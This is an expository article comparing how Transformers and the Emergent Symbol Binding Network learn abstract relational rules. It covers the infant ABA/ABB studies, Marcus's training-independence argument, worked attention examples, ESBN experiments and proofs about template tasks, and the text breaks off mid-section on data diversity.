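# Transformers and Symbol-Binding Networks: Why They Differ in Learning Abstract Relational Rules

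## Abstract rules, symbol binding and how a Transformer compares items

An abstract relational rule depends only on how items relate to one another, not on what the items are. For example, the rule "the third item repeats the first" applies to both "cat, dog, cat" and "7, 4, 7". People can apply such rules to new items, but neural networks have a long record of failing to do so. The Transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, now underlies large language models. In experiments from 2020 on, small Transformers that had learned such rules from a handful of items often could not apply them to new ones, while networks with a special memory for linking symbols to items could. Researchers disagree about whether the Transformer's design or its training explains this gap.

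Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022), in *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, contrast the rule "map a to a and b to b" with the rule "map any input to itself". Only the second is abstract, even for a system whose whole vocabulary is a and b. The two rules give identical answers on those inputs, so testing on a and b alone cannot show which one a system has learned.

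### ABA, ABB and the infant experiment

The standard small example comes from developmental psychology. In 1999 Gary Marcus and three colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of synthetic speech made up of three-syllable "sentences". Some infants heard only ABA sentences, such as "ga ti ga", and others heard only ABB sentences, such as "ga ti ti". Then every infant heard both patterns in new syllables, "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Because the syllables were new, the infants could not tell the patterns apart by having learned which syllable tends to follow which. Fifteen of the 16 infants listened longer to the pattern they had not been trained on, which the experimenters took as a sign that it surprised them.

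Two follow-up experiments ruled out simpler explanations. The pattern of voiced and unvoiced consonants in the original sentences partly revealed the answer, so the second experiment used syllables without that clue. The third compared AAB with ABB, so infants could not succeed merely by noticing that a syllable came twice in a row. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants extract relations between placeholders, such as "item one is the same as item three".

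The result entered the textbooks but has not held up well. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, repeated the experiment with the original recordings on 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories and found no difference in listening time. Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026), in *ManyBabies 3*, analysed 650 infants aged five to twelve months from 30 laboratories, using new syllables that sound distinct in many languages. They estimated the difference at zero, plus or minus about 3 per cent of listening time, whereas infants in the first 1999 experiment had listened 40 per cent longer to the unfamiliar pattern.

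The replications matter less for the question about networks. Distinguishing ABA from ABB is a good test of a network whether or not infants can do it, and adults plainly do generalise in this way. But we can no longer fault a network simply for failing to match what seven-month-olds were reported to do after two minutes of listening.

### Why learning about particular items is not enough

The infant study was meant to challenge the neural networks of its day, and a smaller task shows why Marcus expected them to fail. A network receives a string of four digits, each 0 or 1, and must return the same string. Each digit has its own input and output unit. The training strings 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000 all end in 0. When then given 1111, people answer 1111, but the network that Marcus (2001) describes in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*, generally answered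 1110.

The cause is back-propagation, the standard training method, which changes each connection in proportion to the activity of the unit where it starts. The fourth input unit was always at 0, so its connections kept their random starting values. The connections into the fourth output unit change according to that unit's error only. The right answer there had always been 0, so the unit learned to give 0. Nothing the network learned about copying the first three digits carried over to the fourth. Marcus calls this training independence.

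He found the same thing with words. A network with one unit per word learned from "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", but failed to complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket". Training it first on the new word, in sentences such as "the bee sniffs the blicket", did not help. The general claim in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) is that the popular networks of the 1990s could generalise a rule like copying inside their training space but not beyond it. The training space is the set of all inputs that can be assembled from feature values that occurred in training. In the copying example, the string 1100 lies inside this space although it never occurred in training, while 1111 lies outside because no training string had a 1 in the last place.

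The answer 1110 fits the examples as well as 1111 does, so it isn't a blunder. In Marcus's version with ordinary numbers, 2 goes to 2, 4 to 4, 6 to 6 and 8 to 8. Then 7 might go to 7, or it might go to 6 under the rule "leave even numbers alone and subtract one from odd ones". Both rules fit the data, so the answer depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is the tendency of an architecture and its training method to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the same data. A strong bias also limits what a network can learn. A network with a single input unit, whose activity equals the number, and a single connection to a single output unit can only learn functions that multiply the input by one constant and add another. It will therefore copy 7 correctly after training on even numbers, but it could never memorise a telephone directory.

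### Symbols, binding and indirection

Marcus's solution was to give the system symbols. A symbol, or variable, is an internal placeholder, like the x in x + 2, whose representation stays the same whatever item fills it. Binding links a symbol to the item that fills it in the current problem. To handle "ga ti ga", a system might bind X to "ga" and Y to "ti" and store the pattern X Y X. When it then receives "wo fe wo", it changes the bindings but keeps the pattern. The pattern works for new syllables like "wo" because it contains only symbols.

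A system with symbols also needs a way to get from the symbol to the item and back. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols Through Binding in External Memory*, call this indirection. The system binds two representations together, then uses one to refer to and retrieve the other. For example, a pointer in a computer program holds the address of a memory cell, and the program follows that address whatever the cell contains. This lets computers generalise to contents they have not handled before. An eight-bit processor's copy instruction will copy 11111111 correctly even if no earlier string ended in 1.

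An engineer can build binding into a network's architecture before training (built-in binding), or a general-purpose network can develop it during training (learned binding). Marcus's chapter requires neither approach. It lists what any successful system must have: ways to distinguish variables from their instances, represent relations between variables, bind instances to variables, apply operations to any instance, and extract relations from examples. Extracting relations from examples is the hard part for anyone who builds symbols in by hand.

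### The older dispute over symbols

The argument about whether networks need symbols was already a decade old when Marcus entered it. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) observed in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John", a property they call systematicity. This property follows if the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts, as a grammar builds both sentences, but not if a network has one feature for John as lover and a separate, unrelated feature for John as beloved. They concluded that the mind is not a network of that kind at the level of thought, though they allowed that such a network might implement a symbolic system at a lower level.

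That allowance left two projects open. Eliminative connectionists, as their critics named them, hoped that networks would make symbols unnecessary, while implementational connectionists tried to show how networks could implement them. Marcus strengthened the case against the eliminative project by focusing on what networks can learn rather than what they can represent. A multilayer network with suitable connection strengths can copy any string, and his chapter compares its wiring to that of a copying circuit on a chip. But back-propagation does not produce those strengths from a restricted set of examples.

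Defenders of ordinary networks agreed that a new item must share something with the old ones for learning to carry over, but pointed out that the overlap can arise in the network's learned internal representations rather than in the raw input. If, for instance, the perceptual system already registers whether a syllable matches a recent one, then "wo fe wo" and "ga ti ga" look alike at that level, and ordinary statistical learning can learn the pattern they share. But something must still compute sameness for items the system has never encountered, and a Transformer has a part that does something close to this.

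### Three tests that are easy to confuse

Systematic generalisation means applying learned parts or rules correctly to new items or new combinations. Researchers use the phrase for experiments that change different things between training and testing, and a network can pass one test and fail another.

In an unseen-symbol test, the test items never appeared in training. The infant experiment was a test of this kind, as were the experiments of Webb, Sinha and Cohen, who took 100 images of characters, withheld some from training, and tested only on the withheld ones.

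A role-reversal test uses familiar items in a role they never filled during training. For example, a learner who has encountered "John" only as the one who loves must understand a sentence in which John is the one loved. Marcus's blicket example comes close to this, because the network's training sentences included bees sniffing a blicket but never used the word in an "a ... is a ..." sentence. Tests on new combinations of known parts also belong in this category.

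The third kind of test changes the relation itself. A network might learn ABA and ABB and then be tested on AAB, or learn "same" and then be tested on "larger". Binding alone does not guarantee success, because a network could have flawless symbols for first, second and third place and still be unable to compute which of two things is larger. Success on unseen symbols is therefore weak evidence that a network will handle unseen relations.

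Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues further trained T5, a Transformer that Google had already trained on a large body of text, on four artificial tasks, including copying or reversing strings and detecting repetition. In one condition, the test strings came from a new vocabulary. In the other, each class of strings had its own vocabulary during training, and the experimenters swapped the vocabularies for the test. T5 did markedly better on the new vocabulary than on the swapped one in all four tasks. The swapped test is harsher than a plain role reversal because a model may have learned to associate certain words with "yes". That association gives no answer for new words, but it gives the wrong answer for swapped ones.

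### How a Transformer compares items

A Transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input. In a language model these are words or pieces of words, while in an experiment on abstract rules a token may stand for a single letter or image. The model represents each token by an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The central operation in each layer is self-attention, which replaces each vector with a weighted mixture drawn from the whole sequence.

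To work out the weights, the layer makes three versions of each vector. Write X for the table of vectors, with one row per token. The layer multiplies X by three matrices of learned numbers to get the queries Q = XW_Q, the keys K = XW_K and the values V = XW_V. Queries and keys serve for matching, and values are the material that goes into the mixture:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

QKᵀ is the similarity matrix, which holds a score for every pair of positions. Each score is the dot product of one token's query and another's key, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. A large score means a good match. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query vector, keeps them from growing just because the vectors have more entries. The softmax function then turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by raising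 e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the row's total. Multiplying these weights by V produces a mixture of the value vectors for each position.

A stripped-down case makes the consequence visible. Leave out the scaling and the learned matrices, so that each item's vector serves as its own query, key and value. Let A, B, C and D be vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, which means that each has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with the others. The sequence A B A then has this similarity matrix:

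| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Position 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Position 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sequence C D C has the same matrix as A B A, while A B B has a different one, in which positions 2 and 3 match. So at this stage the Transformer has the information needed to apply the rule, with no information about the items themselves. A task that can be solved from such relations alone, such as telling ABA from ABB, is a purely relational task.

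The next step mixes the relation that the layer has computed with the content of the items. The third row holds the scores 1, 0, 1. Softmax turns them into 2.718, 1 and 2.718 over a total of 6.437, which gives weights of 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The output at the third position of A B A is 0.42 A + 0.16 B + 0.42 A, or about 0.84 A + 0.16 B. The weights are the same for C D C, so its output is about 0.84 C + 0.16 D. These two outputs have a dot product of 0, so training a later layer to respond to the first does not teach it to respond to the second.

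The sequence B A A, which follows the ABB pattern, also gives 0.84 A + 0.16 B at its third position, so the same vector stands for two different rules. Real Transformers avoid this collision because they also encode each token's position, but the example shows that the mixture can completely hide the relation.

If the values were three fixed vectors P1, P2 and P3, one for each place in the sequence, instead of the items themselves, the third output would be 0.42 P1 + 0.16 P2 + 0.42 P3 for both A B A and C D C, and 0.16 P1 + 0.42 P2 + 0.42 P3 for any ABB sequence. This is indirection, because the layer matches on the items but retrieves something else. The memory network that Webb, Sinha and Cohen built to bind symbols relies on the same separation between what is matched and what is retrieved.

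The example shows attention before training, and training can improve on it. In A B A the outputs at positions 1 and 3 are identical, while in A B B they differ, so a second layer could recover the rule by comparing them. The simplest form of Marcus's argument also doesn't apply to attention. In his copying network each signal was multiplied only by a fixed connection weight, and an untrained weight was useless. A dot product multiplies one signal by another, so in the stripped-down case it detects a match between two copies of an item the network has never seen.

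The learned matrices bring back part of the old difficulty, though. Under plain gradient descent, which uses back-propagation to correct errors step by step, every change to W_Q or W_K is a combination of the vectors that appeared in training. If a new item's vector is at right angles to all of those, the matrices still treat it as they did at their random start, so a model that learned to match A with A may not match C with C. How often that happens depends on how the embeddings arrange new items relative to old ones, and therefore on how many different items the training included.

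There are three positions on the gap between Transformers and symbol-binding networks. The first is that built-in binding is needed. Webb and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a capacity for variable binding is a necessary component of human-like abstraction. The second is that an ordinary Transformer will learn binding if its training data is diverse enough, meaning that it uses many different items, combinations and rules reasonably evenly. A mathematical proof about unseen symbols supports this view. The third, an intermediate position, is that built-in binding only reduces the amount of data needed. In *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023), Webb, Frankland and colleagues grant that large language models have acquired human-like abstraction in some cases through scale, but point out that this took far more text than a person meets in a lifetime.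 As a Transformer's training grows more varied, the gap should stay open if built-in binding is needed, close if varied data is enough, and close late if built-in binding only saves data.

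## The case that binding must be built in

The case for built-in binding rests on a working example, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), which Sinha, Webb and Cohen introduced in *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (2020). They then tested a revised version on more tasks and against more models, including a Transformer, and presented the results at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021.

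Like Marcus, they argued that a network that learns a rule from particular items tends to tie the rule to those items' features. ESBN prevents this by splitting the work between two streams. One stream turns each image into an embedding but plays no part in applying the rule. The other learns the rule without ever receiving an image or an embedding, so it cannot come to depend on what the items look like. The streams interact only through a memory, where the network stores each embedding next to a vector that the rule-learning stream has produced.

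### How the network works

ESBN has three parts. The encoder is a small image-processing network that turns each 32 × 32 greyscale image into an embedding of 128 numbers. The memory is a two-column table that starts empty and gains one row per image. The controller is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state, here 512 numbers, from each step to the next.

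ESBN's column names are confusing because they reverse the Transformer's usage, in which attention matches queries against keys and retrieves values. ESBN matches against the column called "values", which holds the image embeddings, and retrieves from the column called "keys", which holds the controller's vectors. The keys are the candidates for symbols.

For each image in a problem, the network goes through these steps:

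1. The encoder turns the image into an embedding, z.
2. The controller combines its hidden state with the vector retrieved from memory at the previous step. It produces a new key and a gate g, which is a number between 0 and 1.
3. The network takes the dot product of z with each stored embedding, which gives one similarity score s_i per row. Softmax turns the scores into weights w_i.
4. The network also turns each score into a confidence value, c_i = σ(γs_i + β). The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets γ and β.
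5. The network attaches each confidence value to the end of its row's key, averages the lengthened keys using the weights w_i, and multiplies the result by the gate. The retrieved vector is therefore g Σ w_i (k_i ‖ c_i), where k_i ‖ c_i is key i with c_i attached.
6. The network adds a row to the memory, with the new key in one column and z in the other.

After the last image, the controller runs one extra step to process the last retrieved vector, then gives its answer. The error in that answer trains the encoder and controller together.

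This is indirection from item to symbol, in which the network starts with an image and looks up the key bound to it. The 2020 version could also go from symbol to item. Its controller produced a query, matched it against the stored keys and retrieved an embedding, which a decoder turned back into a picture. The ICLR version left this out because its tasks only required choosing an answer.

### The sequence A B A, step by step

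Let A and B again be vectors of length 1 at right angles, let the gate be 1 throughout, and let γ and β have their starting values of 1 and 0. K1, K2 and K3 are the keys the controller produces at the three steps.

| Step | Image | Scores against stored rows | Retrieved vector | Row added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | zeros | K1, A |
| 2 | B | 0 | K1, with confidence 0.50 | K2, B |
| 3 | A | 1 and 0 | 0.73 K1 + 0.27 K2, with confidence 0.67 | K3, A |

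In the extra step the controller receives a vector made mostly of K1, which indicates that the third item matches the first. For A B B it would receive mostly K2. With larger scores, such as 10 and 0, the weights would be 0.99995 and 0.00005, and the controller would receive almost pure K1.

In ESBN, the sequence C D C produces the same scores as A B A, so the controller receives the same numbers and must give the same answer. A bare attention layer doesn't guarantee this. But ESBN's guarantee depends on its encoder. Embeddings of real images are not exactly perpendicular, so the controller's input will vary somewhat with how similar the images are.

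Step 2 shows why the network needs the confidence value. Softmax over a single score always gives a weight of 1, so the network retrieves K1 even though B does not match A. Only the confidence value reflects the mismatch, at 0.50 instead of the 0.73 a match would have given. Training can widen that gap. With γ at 20 and β at −10, the two values become about 0.00005 and 0.99995.

Webb and colleagues confirmed this by removing the confidence values. ESBN's accuracy at judging whether two images were the same fell to chance level, 50 per cent. They then gave the memory one extra row at the start of every problem, with a key and a value learned in training, and accuracy returned to 100 per cent even without confidence values. With two rows, the softmax weights can themselves show a poor match.

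### Four tasks and a shrinking set of characters

The experiments used 100 pictures, each showing a different Unicode character, and four tasks:

- **Same/different:** decide whether two images show the same character.
- **Relational match-to-sample:** given a source pair and two target pairs, pick the target pair with the same relation as the source. If the source pair shows two identical characters, the answer is the pair that also shows two identical characters.
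- **Distribution-of-three:** a first row shows three characters and a second row shows two of them in any order. Pick the missing one from four options. The task simplifies a rule from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used intelligence test.
- **Identity rules:** a first row follows ABA, ABB or AAA. Complete a second row in the same pattern, using different characters, from four options. This is a visual version of the infant experiment.

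ESBN can solve the identity task with its keys alone. Suppose the first row is A B A and the second begins C D. The right option is C, the fourth image in the sequence, so it retrieves the key stored at step 4. If the first row were A B B, the right option would be D, which retrieves the key stored at step 5. The controller has to learn which key to look for, and it can do so without any information about what C and D look like.

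The number of characters withheld from training, m, was 0, 50, 85 or 95 on every task, and also 98 on same/different, which needs only two characters. When m = 0, the test used familiar characters in new arrangements.

Withholding characters also reduced the number of possible problems. Most training sets held 10,000 problems, out of roughly a billion that 100 characters allow. With 95 characters withheld, the remaining five yielded 40 training problems for same/different, 360 for distribution-of-three and 480 for match-to-sample. Identity rules still had 8,640, because five characters can be combined in many ways over two rows and four options.

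### ESBN against the Transformer

Each figure below is the average test accuracy, in per cent, of ten separately trained networks. All these networks used temporal context normalisation (TCN), which rescales each number in the embeddings using its mean and spread within the problem. TCN helped nearly every model, including ESBN. The Transformer had a single layer.

| Task | Chance | ESBN, 85 withheld | Transformer, 85 withheld | ESBN, 95 withheld | Transformer, 95 withheld |
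|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same/different | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Match-to-sample | 50 | 100 | 99.1 | 95.0 | 79.8 |
| Distribution-of-three | 25 | 99.5 | 92.7 | 99.7 | 32.1 |
| Identity rules | 25 | 99.9 | 92.0 | 99.2 | 67.1 |

On the same/different task, the Transformer fell behind ESBN only when the experimenters withheld 98 characters from training, which left two characters and four training problems. ESBN still scored 100 per cent, while the Transformer scored 72.3 per cent.

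The most striking result is the Transformer's failure on distribution-of-three. Three of the four options always come from the first row, so a model that ruled out the odd one and guessed among the rest would score 33 per cent. The Transformer did no better. Three other rivals, an LSTM without a memory and two networks with other kinds of external memory, also scored between 32 and 35 per cent.

ESBN also learned much faster. It reached nearly perfect training accuracy in 100 to 200 training updates, while the other models took thousands or tens of thousands on every task except same/different. Each update used 32 problems, so a full pass through 10,000 problems takes 313 updates. ESBN had therefore learned the rule before it had gone through its training problems once, and had little opportunity to memorise them.

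An external memory alone does not explain ESBN's advantage. The Neural Turing Machine, a 2014 network, also pairs a controller with an external memory, but its controller receives the image embeddings directly and its memory has no separate columns for symbols and items. With 95 characters withheld, it scored 34.0 per cent on distribution-of-three and 64.9 per cent on identity rules, close to the Transformer. Webb and colleagues attribute ESBN's success to its controller dealing with the images only through the memory.

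Sinha and colleagues had already tested another explanation, that the rival networks fail because the new characters look unfamiliar. They trained an encoder and a decoder on pictures of all 100 characters and froze both before training the rest of each network. That training used 36 distribution-of-three problems built from only three characters, with the other 97 withheld. The networks had to produce the missing picture instead of choosing it. ESBN produced the right character 99 per cent of the time. The LSTM and a simplified Neural Turing Machine, the only rivals in that experiment, solved every training problem and no test problem. Seeing the withheld characters in pretraining did not help these two rivals apply the rule to them.

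The same experiments showed that binding has a limit, because a system can look up the right symbol for a new item and still be unable to produce the item. When the decoder learned only from the training characters, ESBN produced the right picture in 7 per cent of test problems with 50 characters withheld, and in 1 per cent or fewer with more withheld. The decoder had never learned to draw the withheld characters.

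### Evidence that the keys act as symbols

To check whether the keys behave as symbols, Webb and colleagues compared the keys that one network, trained on distribution-of-three with five characters, produced for training characters and for new ones. They plotted the keys along the two directions in which the keys varied most. The keys for the first three images formed three tight clusters, as if they stood for "first image", "second image" and "third image". The training and test keys overlapped almost entirely. The keys for later images were more scattered, but this didn't matter because the task never requires the network to retrieve them.

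However, part of this overlap follows from the design. At step 1 the controller starts from zeros, so K1 is the same vector in every problem. At step 2 it still has retrieved nothing, so K2 does not vary between problems either. Training cannot make these keys depend on the images. K3 can vary only through the confidence value for the match between the first two images, which always differ in this task.

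The retrieved keys are better evidence. When one of the first three characters reappeared later in a problem, the network retrieved a key very close to the one it had stored with that character, whether the character was new or familiar. This shows that matching by similarity carried over to unseen symbols. The ICLR Blog Track's *Symbolic Binding in Neural Networks through Factorized Memory Systems* extended the analysis to all four tasks by retraining ESBN on five characters, and found that the keys appeared independent of the images there too.

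In another experiment, Webb and colleagues replaced the encoder with a single layer of fixed random connections. ESBN did about as well as before: with 95 characters withheld, it scored 100 per cent on distribution-of-three and identity rules, and 93.8 on match-to-sample. The Transformer did much worse, with its score on identity rules falling from 67.1 to 27.5. Even with no characters withheld, it reached only 47.8. Webb and colleagues concluded that ESBN can apply its rules to any set of items, however the network encodes them, which is what we would expect of symbols. But a random layer still gives identical images identical embeddings, and if ESBN needs nothing more from its encoder, it may be relying on a very simple kind of match.

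### Why the symbols count as emergent

The network's symbols are called emergent, although its binding mechanism was designed. The designers fixed the two-column memory, the matching by dot product and the separation between the controller and the images, but they did not specify what any key should stand for. The keys depend on connection strengths that start out random, and training determines how the keys differ from one another and what the controller does when it retrieves one.

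For this reason Webb and colleagues distinguish ESBN from neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with a ready-made symbolic system such as a logic engine or a programming language. ESBN contains no rules and is not told that the tasks have a "first item". It partly meets Marcus's hardest requirement, that a system should extract relations from examples, because it learned the pattern ABA this way. However, it did not have to learn how to link a symbol to an item.

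ESBN's results do not depend on its LSTM, but its controller does need some record of order. In *VSA-based Positional Encoding Can Replace Recurrent Networks in Emergent Symbol Binding*, Carzaniga, Hersche and colleagues kept the two-column memory but replaced the LSTM with a simpler network without a hidden state, and added a vector to each retrieved key to mark its place in the sequence. Their best versions matched or beat the original with less than half the parameters. Without the position vectors, the simpler network could not solve identity rules.

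### From success to necessity

Webb and colleagues went from these results to the claim that binding is a "necessary component" of abstraction like ours. The argument has five steps:

1. People learn abstract rules from few examples and apply them to new items.
2. ESBN does this on four tasks.
3. Rival architectures do not, when their training includes only a handful of items.
4. ESBN differs from its rivals in having binding built in.
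5. Therefore human-like generalisation requires a capacity for binding.

The comparison with people is loose because ESBN started with random connections, while people have years of experience judging what is the same and what is different. ESBN learned distribution-of-three from 360 problems. Sinha and colleagues describe this as approaching human efficiency, though they note that people can solve some Raven problems with no practice. Given people's earlier experience, matching them does not obviously require a network that can learn a rule from five characters with none.

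ESBN's success is the best-supported part of the argument. It held across four tasks and three kinds of encoder, and Carzaniga and colleagues reproduced it.

The rival models did fail, but only when their training was most restricted. With 15 characters in training, the Transformer scored between 92 and 100 per cent on the 85 it had never encountered. On same/different, it needed only five characters and 40 problems to score 100 per cent on the other 95. These results weaken the case that binding must be built in. If the Transformer learned some form of binding, then binding need not be built in, and if it managed without binding, then binding is not necessary for at least this much generalisation to new items.

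A defender of built-in binding can reply that 92 per cent is not mastery of such a simple rule, and that the Transformer may have been exploiting visual resemblances between old and new characters. The random-encoder experiment gives the second point some support, since with 85 characters withheld, the random encoder cut the Transformer's score on identity rules from 92.0 to 48.6 per cent. But the Transformer did just as badly with the random encoder on familiar characters, so the change seems to have impaired its learning of the whole task. It also still scored 100 per cent on same/different with 95 new characters.

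The data also suggest that the Transformer lacked variety in its training characters. On identity rules, its accuracy on new characters rose from 67.1 to 92.0 per cent when it trained on fifteen characters instead of five, though the number of training problems rose only from 8,640 to 10,000. More problems did help another rival, the Relation Net, which compares items in pairs. Its accuracy on identity rules rose from below 50 per cent to 89 or higher when Webb and colleagues gave it 100,000 problems instead of 10,000.

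The claim that binding explains the difference is harder to support, because ESBN differs from the Transformer in several ways at once. It compares embeddings directly, without learned query and key matrices. It passes the strength of the match to the controller as a separate number. It keeps the items' features away from the part that learns the rule. The experiments do not separate the effects of these differences, because they include no network that receives the similarity scores but has no keys, and no Transformer that matches on the items but retrieves fixed symbols.

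Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, give a reason to suspect the similarity scores. They trained ten copies of ESBN to judge whether two shapes were the same. When each shape sat in the centre of its picture, so that matching shapes gave identical pictures, ESBN learned quickly and generalised perfectly to many new kinds of shape. When the shapes appeared in random positions, ESBN could not learn the task at all. Training hardly changed the encoder, so the learning took place in the controller. This suggests that ESBN could already detect identical pictures before training and learned only how to use the result.

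This objection is strongest for same/different, where the controller can answer from the confidence value alone. It is weaker for distribution-of-three and identity rules, where removing the confidence values made no difference and the controller had to work out which earlier item matched. The keys supply that information, though a plain table of similarity scores would contain it too.

The failure of some networks does not establish that all networks need built-in binding. ESBN's success shows that built-in binding, together with the rest of its design, is sufficient for these four tasks. Showing that it is necessary would require an argument that nothing else could work, or at least a wide search for alternatives that included much richer training. In most cases, the experiments used no more than about 10,000 training problems, and no model had learned any other task beforehand.

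Even if we accept the conclusion, it also does not imply that binding must be built in, because a system can learn to bind. Webb and colleagues grant that the Neural Turing Machine can implement variable binding in principle. They cite a 2019 study by Catherine Chen and colleagues in which such a network applied learned structure to new items after training on a dense sample of possible ones. They answer that binding does not emerge in practice from limited experience, whereas ESBN has it from the start.

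That answer is the most defensible form of the position, and the results with five characters support it. But it makes the need for built-in binding depend on how much training a network gets and how varied that training is. Webb has since given much more weight to training. Griffiths, Lake, Webb and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that modern neural networks show abilities once thought to need explicit symbol processing. Li and Webb (2026) conclude in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* that the main driver of these mechanisms is the diversity of the training data, not the architecture.

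## The case that varied training data is enough

The Transformer that Webb and colleagues tested did better on new characters when they trained it on more characters. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. They proved that a wide Transformer can learn any rule in a large family and apply it to symbols it has never seen, if its training data are plentiful and varied enough. They also proved that a standard fully connected network cannot do this, however much data it has, and that large Transformers struggle with the very simple task of copying an unseen symbol.

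### Template tasks

Boix-Adserà and colleagues write each rule as a set of templates. A template is a string that contains wildcards, written as Greek letters. To turn a template into an example, we replace every wildcard with a symbol. Different wildcards must get different symbols, and no wildcard may get a symbol that the template already contains. The template ααβST can become QQRST, but not QQQST, which gives α and β the same symbol, or QQSST, which gives β the symbol S.

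A template task pairs each template with an answer. The same/different task has two templates, αα with the answer +1 and αβ with −1. Its training set might contain AA and BB with the answer +1, and AB and BA with −1. The test uses only unseen symbols, so the model has to answer +1 to CC and −1 to CD.

Many other tasks fit this scheme. The patterns from the infant experiment become αβα and αββ. The program "α=1; β=−1; print(α)" has the answer +1 whatever the two variables are named. All four of Webb and colleagues' tasks also fit if a token replaces each picture. Match-to-sample needs 40 templates. Distribution-of-three needs 144, because there are 6 possible orders for the second row and 24 for the options.

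The scheme's templates record only which places hold the same symbol and which hold particular fixed symbols, so they cannot express "pick the larger number" for numbers absent from the model's training data. The scheme also covers only tasks in which all the strings have the same length.

### Why a fully connected network fails

Marcus criticised fully connected networks, or multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. The MLP in the proof has a separate input unit for each symbol in each position, so "C in first position" and "C in second position" are different units.

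Suppose that C and D never appear in training. Their units always stay at 0, so the connections from them keep their random starting values, as in Marcus's copying network. Those values all come from the same distribution, so swapping the unit for "C in second place" with the unit for "D in second place" makes no difference on average over many random starts. This swap turns CC into CD, so trained MLPs must give both strings the same average output, although the right answers are +1 and −1. The best compromise is 0, which has a squared error of 1 on each string, the same error as a network that always answers 0.

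More training data cannot help, because none of it contains C or D. The proof covers stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each example or small batch, and Adam, a widely used variant. Like Marcus's argument, it is about what the network learns in training, not what it can represent.

The result depends on giving each symbol its own input units. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, instead trained MLPs with each symbol represented by a fixed random vector. All symbols then use the same input units, so training on some symbols changes the connections that new symbols will use. These MLPs learned the same/different task and generalized to unseen symbols. One way to do this is with a hidden unit whose weights for the second item are the negatives of its weights for the first, so it gives 0 for any two identical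 items.

In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2024), the same researchers had already found that MLPs reached a lower error than Transformers with less computation on some relational tasks, such as picking the odd one out from a cluster of points. The impossibility proof therefore applies only to MLPs that treat each symbol as a separate unit.

### Why a Transformer succeeds

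The Transformer in the main theorem has one attention layer followed by an MLP, and its width tends to infinity. Boix-Adserà and colleagues train only the last set of weights, which turns the network's internal response to a string into an answer. All earlier weights, including the attention matrices, keep their random starting values.

Training then amounts to kernel regression, which is much easier to analyse. A kernel K(x, x′) scores how alike two strings are, here by taking the dot product of the network's internal responses to them. Kernel regression can use only these scores to compare strings. To predict the answer for a new string, it multiplies the string's score against each training string by a weight fitted to the training answers, then adds up the results.

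For same/different, take a new string and the training strings that share no symbols with it. There are only four possible scores, which form a 2 × 2 matrix that Boix-Adserà and colleagues call N:

| | Training string of type αα | Training string of type αβ |
|---|---|---|
| New string of type αα | K(AA, BB) | K(AA, BC) |
| New string of type αβ | K(BC, AA) | K(AB, CD) |

In the MLP's kernel, the score depends only on the number of positions where two strings have the same symbol. That number is 0 in all four cases, so all four scores are equal and the matrix is singular, with two identical rows. If every score is 1, and u and v are the total weights on the training strings of type αα and type αβ, then the prediction for both CC and CD is u + v, which cannot equal both +1 and −1.

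Suppose the scores are 3 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 2 in the bottom row. These numbers are made up, but any matrix with independent rows would work. We need 3u + v = 1 and u + 2v = −1, which gives u = 0.6 and v = −0.8. With these weights, the prediction is +1 for every pair of identical new symbols and −1 for every pair of different ones.

The Transformer's scores do differ in this way because attention compares the items within a string. In a very wide network with random attention matrices, two places that hold the same symbol get nearly equal attention scores, apart from a contribution from their positions, while places that hold different symbols get unrelated scores. A random attention head therefore spreads its weight almost evenly over CC but usually gives more weight to one symbol in CD. This holds for any symbols, so later layers can use it to distinguish the two templates.

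The proof extends this to any finite set of templates, provided that no string can come from two of them. N then has one row and one column for each template. N is nonsingular for almost every choice of the four numbers that set the strengths of the attention and the position signal and the shape of the MLP's activation function.

If the training data vary enough, most pairs of training strings share no symbols, so most of their scores are the ones in N. A new string then has nearly the same scores as the training strings from its own template, and the prediction lands close to the average of their answers. Boix-Adserà and colleagues put a limit on the remaining error:

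|prediction − right answer| ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

Here n is the number of training examples and ρ measures data diversity. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn), so choosing a smaller δ makes it more certain but looser. The constants C and c depend on the templates and the network's settings, but not on n or ρ. More examples shrink only the part of the limit that contains n. The part that contains ρ stays the same if all the examples use the same few symbols.

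### How varied the data must be

ρ is 1 divided by the highest probability of any symbol appearing among the substitutions for any one template. In same/different with V equally common symbols, a string of type αβ uses two of them, so each symbol has a probability of 2/V, and ρ = V/2.

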